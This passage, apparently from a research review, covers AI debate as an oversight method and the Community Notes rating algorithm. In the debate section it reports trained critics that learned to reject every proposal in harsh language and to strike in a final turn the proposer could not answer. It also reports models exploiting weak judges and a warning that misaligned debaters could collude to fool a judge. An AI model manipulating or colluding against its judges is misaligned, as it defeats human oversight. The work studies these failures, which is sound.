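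The lies are harmless only while the judge detects enough of them. If the judge rejected right and wrong solutions equally often, the reward would no longer favor the right ones. The word limit prevented that here, but it also stops the critic from explaining subtle mistakes at length, and those are the mistakes a weak judge most needs help with.

In a separate experiment, the team tried to train an honest critic by rewarding it whenever it led the judge to the correct verdict, as determined by the true answers. The critic improved only slowly, although a version trained just to classify solutions learned to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. The main difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge, which may have been too erratic or too resistant to changing its verdict.

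### A critic that beat the judge

Wells and colleagues trained a similar pair of debaters, with less reassuring results. The proposer wrote solutions to mathematics problems, a critic attacked them, and a weaker model judged. The proposer became more accurate, and with the weaker of two judges it ended up more accurate than a proposer trained without a critic. But the judge also rejected correct solutions more and more often. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its closing statement, when the proposer could no longer answer.

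The proposer could keep improving because the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. Even if the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is more likely than a wrong one to score above the group's average. The results come from one training run per version, and Wells and colleagues describe them as "signs-of-life".

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
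|---|---|---|
| Problems | The model still had much to learn | The model could already solve most of them |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 550 words |
| What the critic is paid for | Rejection of the solution | Rejection of the solution |
| Who speaks last | The critic, in the main version | The critic |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose |
| Judge | Stayed accurate for much longer than the baseline's judge | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

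Wells and colleagues blame the critic's reward and the fact that it spoke last. Kenton and colleagues instead point to the easier problems in that experiment. The model had nearly mastered both solving and checking them from the start, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its private reasoning. A model with little left to learn about the mathematics can gain mainly by becoming more persuasive.

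The critic's reward and last word can't be enough to explain the result, since the main version of the DeepMind experiment had both. The length of the critiques seems at least as important. Wells and colleagues allowed several times as many words, and the DeepMind critic also came to dominate when its critiques had no length limit. But the experiments also used different models and judges, so comparing them can't isolate one cause.

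It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the best of many attempts instead of training the debaters. Improving both sides worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving only the proposer against a fixed critic. In preliminary DeepMind experiments, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Selection can miss rare strategies, so this method may understate how far a proposer can learn to get around a fixed critic. Both groups found that extra rounds can help when the judge is vulnerable.

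### Which judges can use a critique

A critique helps only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can use it. Elasky and colleagues tested this without training, on programming and logic puzzles where the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic could agree or disagree. They scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

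Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no measurable effect in the other two. In those three, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge classified answers about equally well, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims without testing them. One independent critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

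Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer during training reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. By that logic, the baseline judge at DeepMind made the more damaging kind of error. However, the collapse under an unlimited critic shows that enough wrongful rejections can also ruin training.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later paper by Elasky and colleagues, describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability. Irving and Askell had suspected a similar threshold for human judges.

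Debate does not reliably help AI judges as much as it helped people in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. The researchers gave the same debates to AI judges, which often knew the facts already. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers instructed judges to hold a false general belief, debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors but made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate. The declines came from ordinary argument, since these debaters had not been trained to win.

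### How quickly a judge gives way

How quickly a model learns to exploit its judge might depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared these explanations by training two very small models on school mathematics against several frozen judges, with no critic. In one pair of runs, a judge with 3 billion parameters had a larger lead over its trainee than a judge with 7 billion had over a different trainee, so if the gap set the pace, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long. It reached the paper's main threshold for being fooled after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the larger judge.

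Training also fooled judges less when they started out better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Against the smaller trainee, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 45% to 99% for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 16% to 47% for one with 7 billion. For example, the larger judge accepted a fluent solution whose only mistake was in the final addition, where 5 + 8 + 28 became 31.

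This favors improving judges, but the evidence is limited. Wang tested only 12 combinations, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the trainee, so the results provide little evidence about judges that supervise much more capable systems. Judges of similar size from different model families also differed widely, so size is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be.

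### Prover-estimator debate and a safety case

Better judges would not solve the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which an argument contains an error that neither debater can locate. Prover-estimator debate is a theoretical response in which a prover breaks its argument into subclaims and an estimator assigns each one a probability (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*). In earlier protocols, a debater who couldn't name the false step lost. The estimator can express doubt without naming that step, and the reward is meant to keep the prover from winning by hiding a flaw.

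The protocol requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. A long chain in which every step is essential is unstable, because tiny doubts about the steps add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument with several independent lines of support could be stable. The protocol gives no answer to an unstable question, which is safe but useless if many important questions are unstable.

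The protocol also lacks cross-examination, so a word could still change meaning between subclaims, as "the iceberg" did in OpenAI's experiments. Guan and Hou built the first complete version with trained language-model agents. Their paper, *When Debate Fails*, reports misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

Buhl and colleagues describe what else a developer would have to prove before relying on debate. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It depends on four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means being mostly correct, the error rate stays low as training continues during use, and the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. The last claim holds only where a few mistakes do little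 damage, so the agent works in an isolated data center that the company regularly resets.

The second claim assumes reliable human input. In the sketch, an AI model that imitates human judges decides the debates. The judges' random mistakes should cancel out over many rounds, but systematic ones won't, because debaters can learn to trigger them during training. Buhl and colleagues would compare human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but they acknowledge that good results there may not extend to questions without checkable answers. They expect reliable human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way.

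The case for debate also assumes that the debaters compete. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge, so debate training has to begin with models that do not yet collude.

### Juries

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes juries as a partial remedy for systematic error. Debaters can tailor an argument to a single judge's blind spots, but an argument that misleads one juror should fail with others who have different blind spots. A majority vote can still amplify a bias that jurors share.

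The effect of shared errors has a simple formula. Suppose each of *K* judges errs with probability *ε*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*. The variance of the panel's average error is then

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

Averaging the scores of seven independent judges reduces the variance to one seventh of a single judge's. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is still 83% of a single judge's, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 80%. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found errors shared to a similar extent. The best panel of three reached 89.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

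Carro and colleagues found similar limits with AI panels in debate. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different assigned personalities, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

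Such a panel has not yet faced a debater trained on its verdicts. If training rewards a debater for winning the panel's majority, the debater gains little from an error that only one juror makes and will learn to exploit errors that most jurors share.

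## Community notes: how the rating algorithm works and how it was first tested

A crowd of volunteers, like a panel of judges, gains little from members who have the same blind spots, which is a problem when many of them share a political outlook. Community notes is designed to correct for this with an algorithm that estimates each rater's outlook from past ratings, then discounts any support for a note that the outlook can explain. Twitter, now X, developed the method during a pilot called Birdwatch, which began in January 2021. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe it as the core of the systems that X and Meta use today.

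### From draft to display

A proposed note is usually one or two sentences with links to sources. Other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the algorithm records these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. In the pilot, contributors could browse a separate page of notes that needed ratings. But Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch* that most ratings came from contributors who happened to see a note while using Twitter as usual. A note's raters were therefore not a random sample of contributors, because those who followed a post's author were more likely to rate notes on that post.

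The algorithm turns the ratings into a helpfulness score, and a note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear under the post. In the pilot, a note with a score of −0.08 or lower received the label "not helpful", and a note with a score in between needed more ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's algorithm currently recalculates the scores every hour, and a note that passes waits through a short preview period before the public sees it. Its status can change until X locks it two weeks after the note's creation.

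### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The algorithm assumes that several things besides a note's quality influence each rating. It predicts the rating that person *u* gives to note *n* as

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* | Overall mean | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| *i*ᵤ | Rater leniency | How much more readily this person does so than others |
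| *i*ₙ | Note helpfulness | How much better the note does than the other terms predict |
| *f*ᵤ | Rater viewpoint | The person's position on a scale from one side to the other |
| *f*ₙ | Note viewpoint | The note's position on the same scale |

The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating when they are on the same side, because the signs match, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Only *i*ₙ counts as the note's helpfulness score, so a note gets no credit for lenient raters or for raters who like its politics.

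The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, without data on who is a Democrat or a Republican. It searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces the ratings, and people who rate the same notes in similar ways get similar viewpoint numbers. Film recommendation systems use the same technique, called matrix factorization, to predict what each person will like based on the match between person and film. Community notes estimates the match between rater and note in order to remove its effect.

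The search minimizes the following sum over all ratings *r*:

(*r* − predicted rating)² + 0.15(*μ*² + *i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ²) + 0.03(*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The first part is the squared prediction error. The rest is a penalty on large values, called regularization, which stops a few ratings from producing an extreme score. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes as much of the rating pattern as it can to viewpoint before attributing the rest to the note's helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they considered it worse to publish a bad note than to miss a good one.

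The algorithm uses a single number to represent everything on which raters regularly disagree. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second number, but the typical error on ratings not used to fit the model fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. Keeping the model simple was therefore reasonable for a small American pilot, but it means the algorithm can discount a bias only if it lies along the main divide between raters. If both political camps share a mistaken belief, a note that repeats it looks like one with broad support.

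### Why a hundred supporters can lose to five opponents

The effect is easiest to see without the penalties. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and they form a left camp with viewpoint −0.5 and a right camp with viewpoint +0.5. All 100 raters from the left camp call a note helpful, and all five from the right camp call it unhelpful. The model fits these ratings exactly if

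0.2 + *i*ₙ − 0.5*f*ₙ = 1

0.2 + *i*ₙ + 0.5*f*ₙ = 0

Adding the equations gives 0.4 + 2*i*ₙ = 1, so the note's helpfulness is 0.3. Its viewpoint is −1. The note stays hidden, although 95% of the raters called it helpful. If both camps call it helpful, its helpfulness is 0.8, its viewpoint is 0, and X displays it.

Another thousand supporters from the left camp would change nothing, because the equations depend on the average rating within each camp. If a share *a* of the left camp and a share *b* of the right camp call the note helpful and everyone else calls it unhelpful, then

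*i*ₙ = (*a* + *b*)/2 − 0.2 and *f*ₙ = *b* − *a*

| Left camp, helpful ratings | Right camp, helpful ratings | Plain average | Note helpfulness | Note viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0 of 5 | 95% | 0.3 | −1.0 | Hidden |
| 100 of 100 | 1 of 5 | 96% | 0.4 | −0.8 | Hidden |
| 100 of 100 | 3 of 5 | 98% | 0.6 | −0.4 | Displayed |
| 100 of 100 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.8 | 0.0 | Displayed |

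With one supporter from the right camp, the note reaches 0.40 but stays hidden because X also requires a note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In this example, a note that everyone on the left supports also needs support from more than half of the right.

The drawback of this protection is that each rater in the smaller camp has much more influence. One changed vote in the right camp moves the note's helpfulness by 0.1, while one in the left camp moves it by 0.005, so a careless or dishonest rating does twenty times as much damage if it comes from the smaller camp.

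Restoring the penalties hardly changes the result for the 100 supporters and five opponents, but it makes it harder for notes with few ratings to score highly. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on helpfulness works like about nine extra ratings that pull the score toward zero. In the example, unanimous support from four raters in each camp gives a score of only 0.38, and five in each camp bring it to 0.42. So a note needs a certain number of ratings, although no number from one side is enough. The penalties can even cause an additional "helpful" rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint to lower its score, because the algorithm may attribute more of the note's support to viewpoint.

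### Which raters count

The algorithm in the pilot ran twice. The first run used everyone who had rated at least ten notes, and gave a provisional label to each note with at least five ratings. The algorithm then checked how often each rater agreed with the labels "helpful" and "not helpful", and dropped anyone who agreed less than 66% of the time. The second run used only the remaining raters and set the final labels. Truong and colleagues describe a similar two-thirds requirement in the version X published in 2025.

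Raters could have built a good record by copying others, so the pilot judged them only on early ratings. A rating counted toward the record if it was among a note's first five and came within 48 hours of the note's creation, before Twitter published any ratings. Raters who wrote notes also needed at least five times as many helpful notes as unhelpful ones. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

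That is a large cut, and the filter bases it on agreement with the outcome, which is only a proxy for accuracy. It should remove people who click at random. But it also penalizes a rater who was right when most others were wrong, and it can't identify someone who rates most notes honestly and misjudges only the few they care about. It depends on the first run being mostly right, and in simulations by Truong and colleagues it stopped working once enough hostile raters had shifted the consensus.

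### Paid raters with nothing to gain

Two experiments provide separate support for the idea that ordinary people can judge misinformation. Both averaged ratings from groups, weighting Democrats and Republicans equally, rather than using the bridging algorithm. That weighting requires the operator to know each rater's politics.

Allen and colleagues, whose small crowds matched professional fact-checkers, used 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected as candidates for fact-checking. If most of the three professionals had called one article true but not another, a crowd of 26 who saw the publisher's name rated the first one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three professionals agreed, and between 74% and 78% for the others. Some of the crowd's apparent mistakes were therefore on articles that also divided the professionals.

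Individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. Removing the half with less political knowledge did not significantly improve the judgments of a crowd of 26, but it allowed a smaller crowd to do as well. This is encouraging for open participation because it suggests that honest people who know little do not spoil the result as long as others in the group know more.

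Allen and colleagues could not audit how Facebook chose the articles, which could have been unusually easy. When they repeated the analysis on headlines that researchers had picked for an earlier study, the crowd did considerably better, so Facebook's set was probably harder.

Allen and colleagues assigned the articles at random. Participants had nothing to gain by misrating them, but they also earned no bonus for accurate ratings. The researchers decided against a bonus because rewarding agreement with fact-checkers would have exposed the crowd to the accusations of liberal bias that fact-checkers face.

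### Telling raters that their answers matter

Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, had already given raters a reason to misrepresent their views. Each of 984 Americans from an online survey panel rated how much they trusted 30 news websites from a set of 89. The set included mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published mostly false stories. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the raters that the overall results would go to Facebook, with the goal of showing its users more content from the trusted sites. A partisan in this group could hope to promote a favorite site by claiming to trust it.

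Some participants probably answered strategically. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in the same site was slightly larger among people who knew about Facebook, as strategic answers would produce, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, which makes it weaker evidence. The exaggeration was about equal on both sides, so it canceled out in the balanced average. The crowd's ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.877 in the informed group and 0.868 in the other group, a difference well within chance.

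Allen and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to worry much about partisans gaming a crowd. It supports that conclusion for people whom an operator invites, but these participants had little incentive to game the ratings. Each site received well over a hundred ratings from the informed group, so one person could barely move the average, and participants could not choose which sites to rate. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that people might take their influence more seriously if the platform itself ran the survey. They expected any inflation to cancel out if it was symmetric, but an open platform can't guarantee symmetry.

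Participants in the experiment also made an honest error that balancing the two parties' ratings could not remove. They recognized only about 30% of the sites and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest, so a reputable but obscure outlet would get a low score from both parties. Epstein and colleagues advised against relying only on people who know a site, because those who believe false news are also more likely to visit the sites that publish it. They suggested showing raters sample articles instead.

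### Volunteers in the Birdwatch pilot

Birdwatch was the first of these tests in which people chose to take part and decided for themselves what to rate. To join, the first contributors still had to live in the United States, verify a phone number with a trusted American carrier, use two-factor authentication and have no rule violations in the previous year. These conditions made it harder for one person to run many accounts. After 45 weeks, 2,558 people had written 15,368 notes, and 7,544 people had contributed about 160,000 ratings.

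Community Notes contributors had more to gain by misrating notes than the paid participants did, because their ratings helped decide which notes appeared on real posts, including posts by politicians they supported or opposed.

Allen, Martel and Rand studied how politics affected their behavior. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. The ratings of notes showed a similar divide:

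| | Notes by Democrats rated helpful | Notes by Republicans rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic raters | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republican raters | 25.9% | 87.1% |

These gaps meant that a note's average rating depended heavily on who happened to see it, whatever the raters' motives. They do not prove that anyone rated dishonestly. A rater may sincerely find a note unconvincing because it contradicts something they believe, and people may also write worse notes about their opponents.

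This was a serious problem for the pilot's original rule, which recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A Republican's note with typical ratings would have passed if only Republicans rated it and fallen far short if only Democrats did. Outside researchers had also warned that coordinated groups could abuse the rule. The bridging algorithm that replaced it made partisan ratings useful, because it estimates viewpoints from them.

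### What Twitter measured

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the new algorithm on Twitter users outside the pilot. They showed people potentially misleading tweets, with or without a note, and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. Another group saw the notes and rated how helpful they were.

In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, notes selected by the bridging method made respondents 41% less likely to agree with the claim. Notes that passed the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%, the same as the average for all notes in the survey. The bridging method's notes also scored higher for helpfulness than those chosen by the baseline methods, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and about three among Democrats. If the old rule had favored notes that appealed mainly to Democrats, a method that looks for support from both sides should produce this pattern.

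The advantage over the old rule is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because the team used the December survey to choose among several algorithms. The algorithm that scores best in such a comparison tends to look better than it is, since its score is partly due to luck. A second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents, tested the chosen algorithm on new notes, which reduced agreement by 26%. That is still a substantial effect, but the survey included only notes that the new algorithm had scored highly, so it could not repeat the comparison with the old rule.

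Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. But many of the remaining Republicans were neutral, and the notes reduced belief in the tweets' claims by similar amounts in both parties.

The result also depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the tweet was "accurate", the notes had no significant effect. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth. If so, asking about the specific claim better tests what a reader has learned, but correcting one fact may not change the reader's general opinion.

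In another experiment, Twitter randomly chose which users would see notes during ordinary use of the site. Those who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts with notes. This is stronger evidence of practical value than survey answers, since nobody had asked these users to read carefully.

The survey respondents had nothing to gain by misrating a note, because their answers did not determine whether it appeared. The team also excluded Birdwatch contributors from the surveys. The contributors whose ratings the algorithm used did have a motive to misrate notes, but the researchers did not measure how many acted on it or how much influence a determined group could have. Wojcik and colleagues argued that bridging and the rater filter provide some resistance to manipulation, but they considered an analysis of deliberate attacks "beyond the scope" of their paper.

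## Community notes after the rating was opened to everyone

After 45 weeks, the Birdwatch pilot had 7,544 raters, all in the United States. By June 2026, 1,408,000 people around the world had written or rated at least one note, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose analysis has since been updated with newer data.

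### A larger and less even crowd

The expansion began after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The company opened the program country by country, and by the second half of 2024 it was admitting users from anywhere. For most of the program's first two years, fewer than 1,000 people a month had written notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues now count about 40,000 a month, or 605,000 including people who only rate.

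In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) list the entry conditions that remain: six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. Newcomers start as raters and may write notes only after enough of their ratings have matched the final outcomes. But a verified phone number doesn't prove that its owner has only one account.

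Contributors are also divided by language. In the first four years they wrote notes in 103 languages, and only 16% of authors used more than one, so a note in a less common language depends on a much smaller group of raters. Since 2024, the most active 1% of authors have written 36% of the published notes. The most prolific account of the first four years wrote 33,186 notes, and Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, traced it to a security startup that automatically flags cryptocurrency scams. The notes linked to the startup's own website, so it had a commercial interest, but that doesn't make its warnings wrong.

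Other platforms have copied the system. Meta began testing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025, TikTok has a version called Footnotes, and Google has tested one on YouTube. Truong and colleagues cite 2025 company figures of about 70,000 contributors at Meta and more than 80,000 at TikTok. Neither company gives outside researchers access to its data or algorithm, so almost everything known about how such systems perform comes from X.

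In July 2025 X also began letting people run AI programs that write notes, though human raters still decide which notes appear. A count in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program.

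AI can write more notes, but it doesn't supply the ratings they need. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, treat raters' attention as the main limit and describe admission tests and quotas that ration it among AI writers. They conclude that AI notes add to human contributions. However, the team includes X employees, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues find that humans now contribute far fewer published notes than at the program's peak.

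### How many notes appear, and how late

From January 2021 to January 2025, contributors wrote 1,614,743 notes. X displayed 8.3% of them, and 87.7% never received a decision. Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% got one that raters found helpful.

| Period | Share of notes displayed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to January 2025 | 8.3% | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| March 2024, the peak month | 13.1% | Truong and colleagues |
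| May 2025 | 8.2% | Truong and colleagues |
| January 2024 to June 2026 | 9.4% | Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues |
| November 2025 to August 2026 | 10.7% | Calculated from Laprevotte |

The last row suggests the decline has stopped, although the researchers may not have selected notes in exactly the same way. AI writers may be better at producing notes that raters accept. In late 2025, X also added a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings.

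These percentages make the system look somewhat worse than it is. Many contributors write notes arguing that a post needs no correction. X never displays these notes, but they still count in the total. Meta reports publishing about 6% of its notes, so the low share isn't unique to X.

The average delay of 26 hours needs a similar qualification. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found an average of 21.7 hours between a note's creation and its approval, but a median of 6.2 hours. Some very slow notes raise the average.

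Later ratings can reverse a note's approval. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Notes about politics and health were more likely to disappear, and those about science and the economy were less likely.

Fewer authors now stay with the program. Of those who first wrote in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Some may give up because nobody sees their notes, but the evidence for this is less clear in the newer data than in an earlier version of the analysis by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. The researchers compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold. Publication raised the chance of a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs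 from −3.3 to 23.5, so the true effect could be zero. About 69% of authors who narrowly missed publication wrote again.

### What a displayed note achieves

The notes that do appear are mostly good. In a study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. Readers also trust notes more than plain warning labels, largely because a note explains what is wrong with the post.

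Displayed notes also slow the spread of false posts. Mohammadi and colleagues review several studies that found this, including one by Renault and colleagues in which notes reduced later reposts by nearly half and replies and quotes by over 30%. People were also more likely to delete their posts once a note was displayed. These results agree with Twitter's experiment during the pilot, so the benefit has carried over to the open system.

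Notes often appear too late to limit a post's spread by much. Renault and colleagues found that notes took 15 hours to appear on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note halves the remaining spread, it prevents about 10% of the total at that point, compared with about 40% if it appears when the post has reached only 20% of its audience. This delay may be why research on X's gradual rollout found only limited reductions in engagement with misinformation across the platform.

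Meta's notes leave similar gaps. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Volunteers tend to choose different posts from professionals, so this figure doesn't measure everything they caught. The US midterms of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since Meta ended its American fact-checking program. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that notes corrected politicians during the campaign, but that many did something other than check a fact.

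### Failure without an attacker

Most notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met all the main publication conditions except the helpfulness score. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in this group, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

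Partisan selection adds to the problem because contributors choose what to rate, and a divisive post attracts people who disagree about the correction as well as the post. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 drew 90 proposed notes, the most of any post in the first four years, but none won enough agreement to appear. Bridging makes this outcome likely even if every rater is sincere. People are often least likely to agree about a correction on the subjects where they most need an accurate one.

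The early tests could not have revealed either problem, because Allen and colleagues paid their raters and assigned the headlines.

### How much manipulation has come to light

People often allege deliberate manipulation, but few cases have been documented. In February 2025 Musk said that Community Notes were "being gamed" (Indicator, 2025). As X's owner, he may have had evidence from account information that outsiders can't see, but his statement doesn't establish who did what or which notes changed.

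Other claims have similar gaps. In October 2024 The Federalist, a conservative outlet, accused Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of sending volunteers to block notes, citing a user of the campaign's chat server. This is evidence that somebody intended to block notes, but not that they succeeded. ActiveFence's *Hijacking Community Notes* alleges coordinated campaigns based on 2,018 posts that promoted a Russian propaganda network, 156 of which had notes. ActiveFence sells protection against online abuse, so it benefits if the threat appears large.

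The best-documented case comes from the 2024 British election. Indicator identified five accounts that worked to remove notes from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives. The accounts rated 97% of the notes on those tweets as unhelpful and repeatedly argued that the tweets needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were rarely active outside the election.

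Identical wording is good evidence of coordination, because five people who only shared an opinion would rarely phrase it the same way. The evidence of impact is weaker. Notes on these tweets disappeared more often than usual, but political notes generally do, so some would probably have disappeared without the group. Indicator also acknowledges that the accounts were sometimes right, and it couldn't establish who ran them. It says the operation may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the program.

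More cases may have occurred than the one documented, because X publishes ratings under pseudonyms and a careful coordinated group would look much like a few people with the same politics. But the known cases can't explain why nearly nine in ten notes remain undecided. That is due much more to sparse ratings and honest disagreement.

### Simulating honest and hostile raters

Nobody can tell a real rater's motives from the data, so Truong and colleagues simulated raters whose motives they knew. They gave each of 10,750 raters a leniency and a viewpoint, and each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a viewpoint. The simulated raters produced about 1.84 million ratings, and the researchers matched the pattern of who rated what, and the proportions of helpful and unhelpful ratings, to X's data. They ran X's published algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the notes' true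 helpfulness.

The researchers measured four error rates. In the table's example, which uses invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 notes are truly helpful, and the algorithm publishes 110 of those along with 50 unhelpful ones.

| Error rate | What it measures | Example | Every rater rates every note | Realistic, sparse ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Helpful notes that stay hidden | 90 of 200 (45%) | 1.3% | Above 40%, and above 80% at worst |
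| Pollution | Published notes that are unhelpful | 50 of 160 (31%) | 7.0% | Almost 80% at worst |
| Infiltration | Unhelpful notes that get published | 50 of 800 (6%) | 2.7% | Rarely above 20% |
| Waste | Hidden notes that are helpful | 90 of 840 (11%) | 0.5% | Rarely above 20% |

All the raters behind these figures are honest. The same decisions can look accurate by one measure and poor by another. Most notes are unhelpful, so an algorithm that hides nearly everything will have low infiltration and waste, but it can still hide almost half of the notes worth showing.

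The algorithm hid more helpful notes when honest raters varied widely in leniency, and published more unhelpful ones when the notes were highly polarized. Both errors increased when raters mostly rated notes from their own side.

In the mildest setting, however, the algorithm mainly misjudged notes close to the publication threshold. In their discussion, the researchers put suppression and pollution in this setting at 30% to 40%, but published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication.

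Truong and colleagues then added raters who rated unhelpful notes honestly but usually marked down helpful ones. Once these raters made up about 12% of the total and marked down helpful notes consistently, suppression and pollution both reached 100%. If they marked down helpful notes only about 70% of the time, the share of such raters needed to cause this breakdown rose to just over 20%.

A second group of hostile raters marked down only the helpful notes that leaned to one side. They had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes. The publication rate of the targeted notes fell from about 20% to about 1%, while notes on the other side appeared as often as before. Ordinary users would find this harder to notice than a general failure, because the system would still seem to work. When honest raters were polarized or chose notes by viewpoint, as real raters do, the share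 of hostile raters needed to hide 90% of the targeted notes fell as low as 5%.

### Why the rater filter doesn't help

X's filter removes raters who often disagree with the algorithm's provisional decisions. When few raters are hostile, those decisions follow the honest majority, so the hostile raters stand out and the filter removes nearly all of them. As hostile raters become more numerous, the filter fails at about the same point as the rest of the system.

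At about 12%, hostile ratings begin to change the provisional decisions themselves. A helpful note that hostile raters mark down no longer counts as helpful, so they appear to have judged it correctly and the honest raters appear to have been wrong. The filter can't correct this because it has no independent information about which notes are good. Against hostile raters who targeted one side, the filter removed mostly honest people, even when it also caught many of the hostile ones.

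The filter's failure coincides with the collapse but may not cause it. When Truong and colleagues switched the filter off, the results hardly changed. The core algorithm therefore seems vulnerable at these shares with or without the filter. A better filter would have to use other evidence, such as checks by outside experts.

### What the simulation covers

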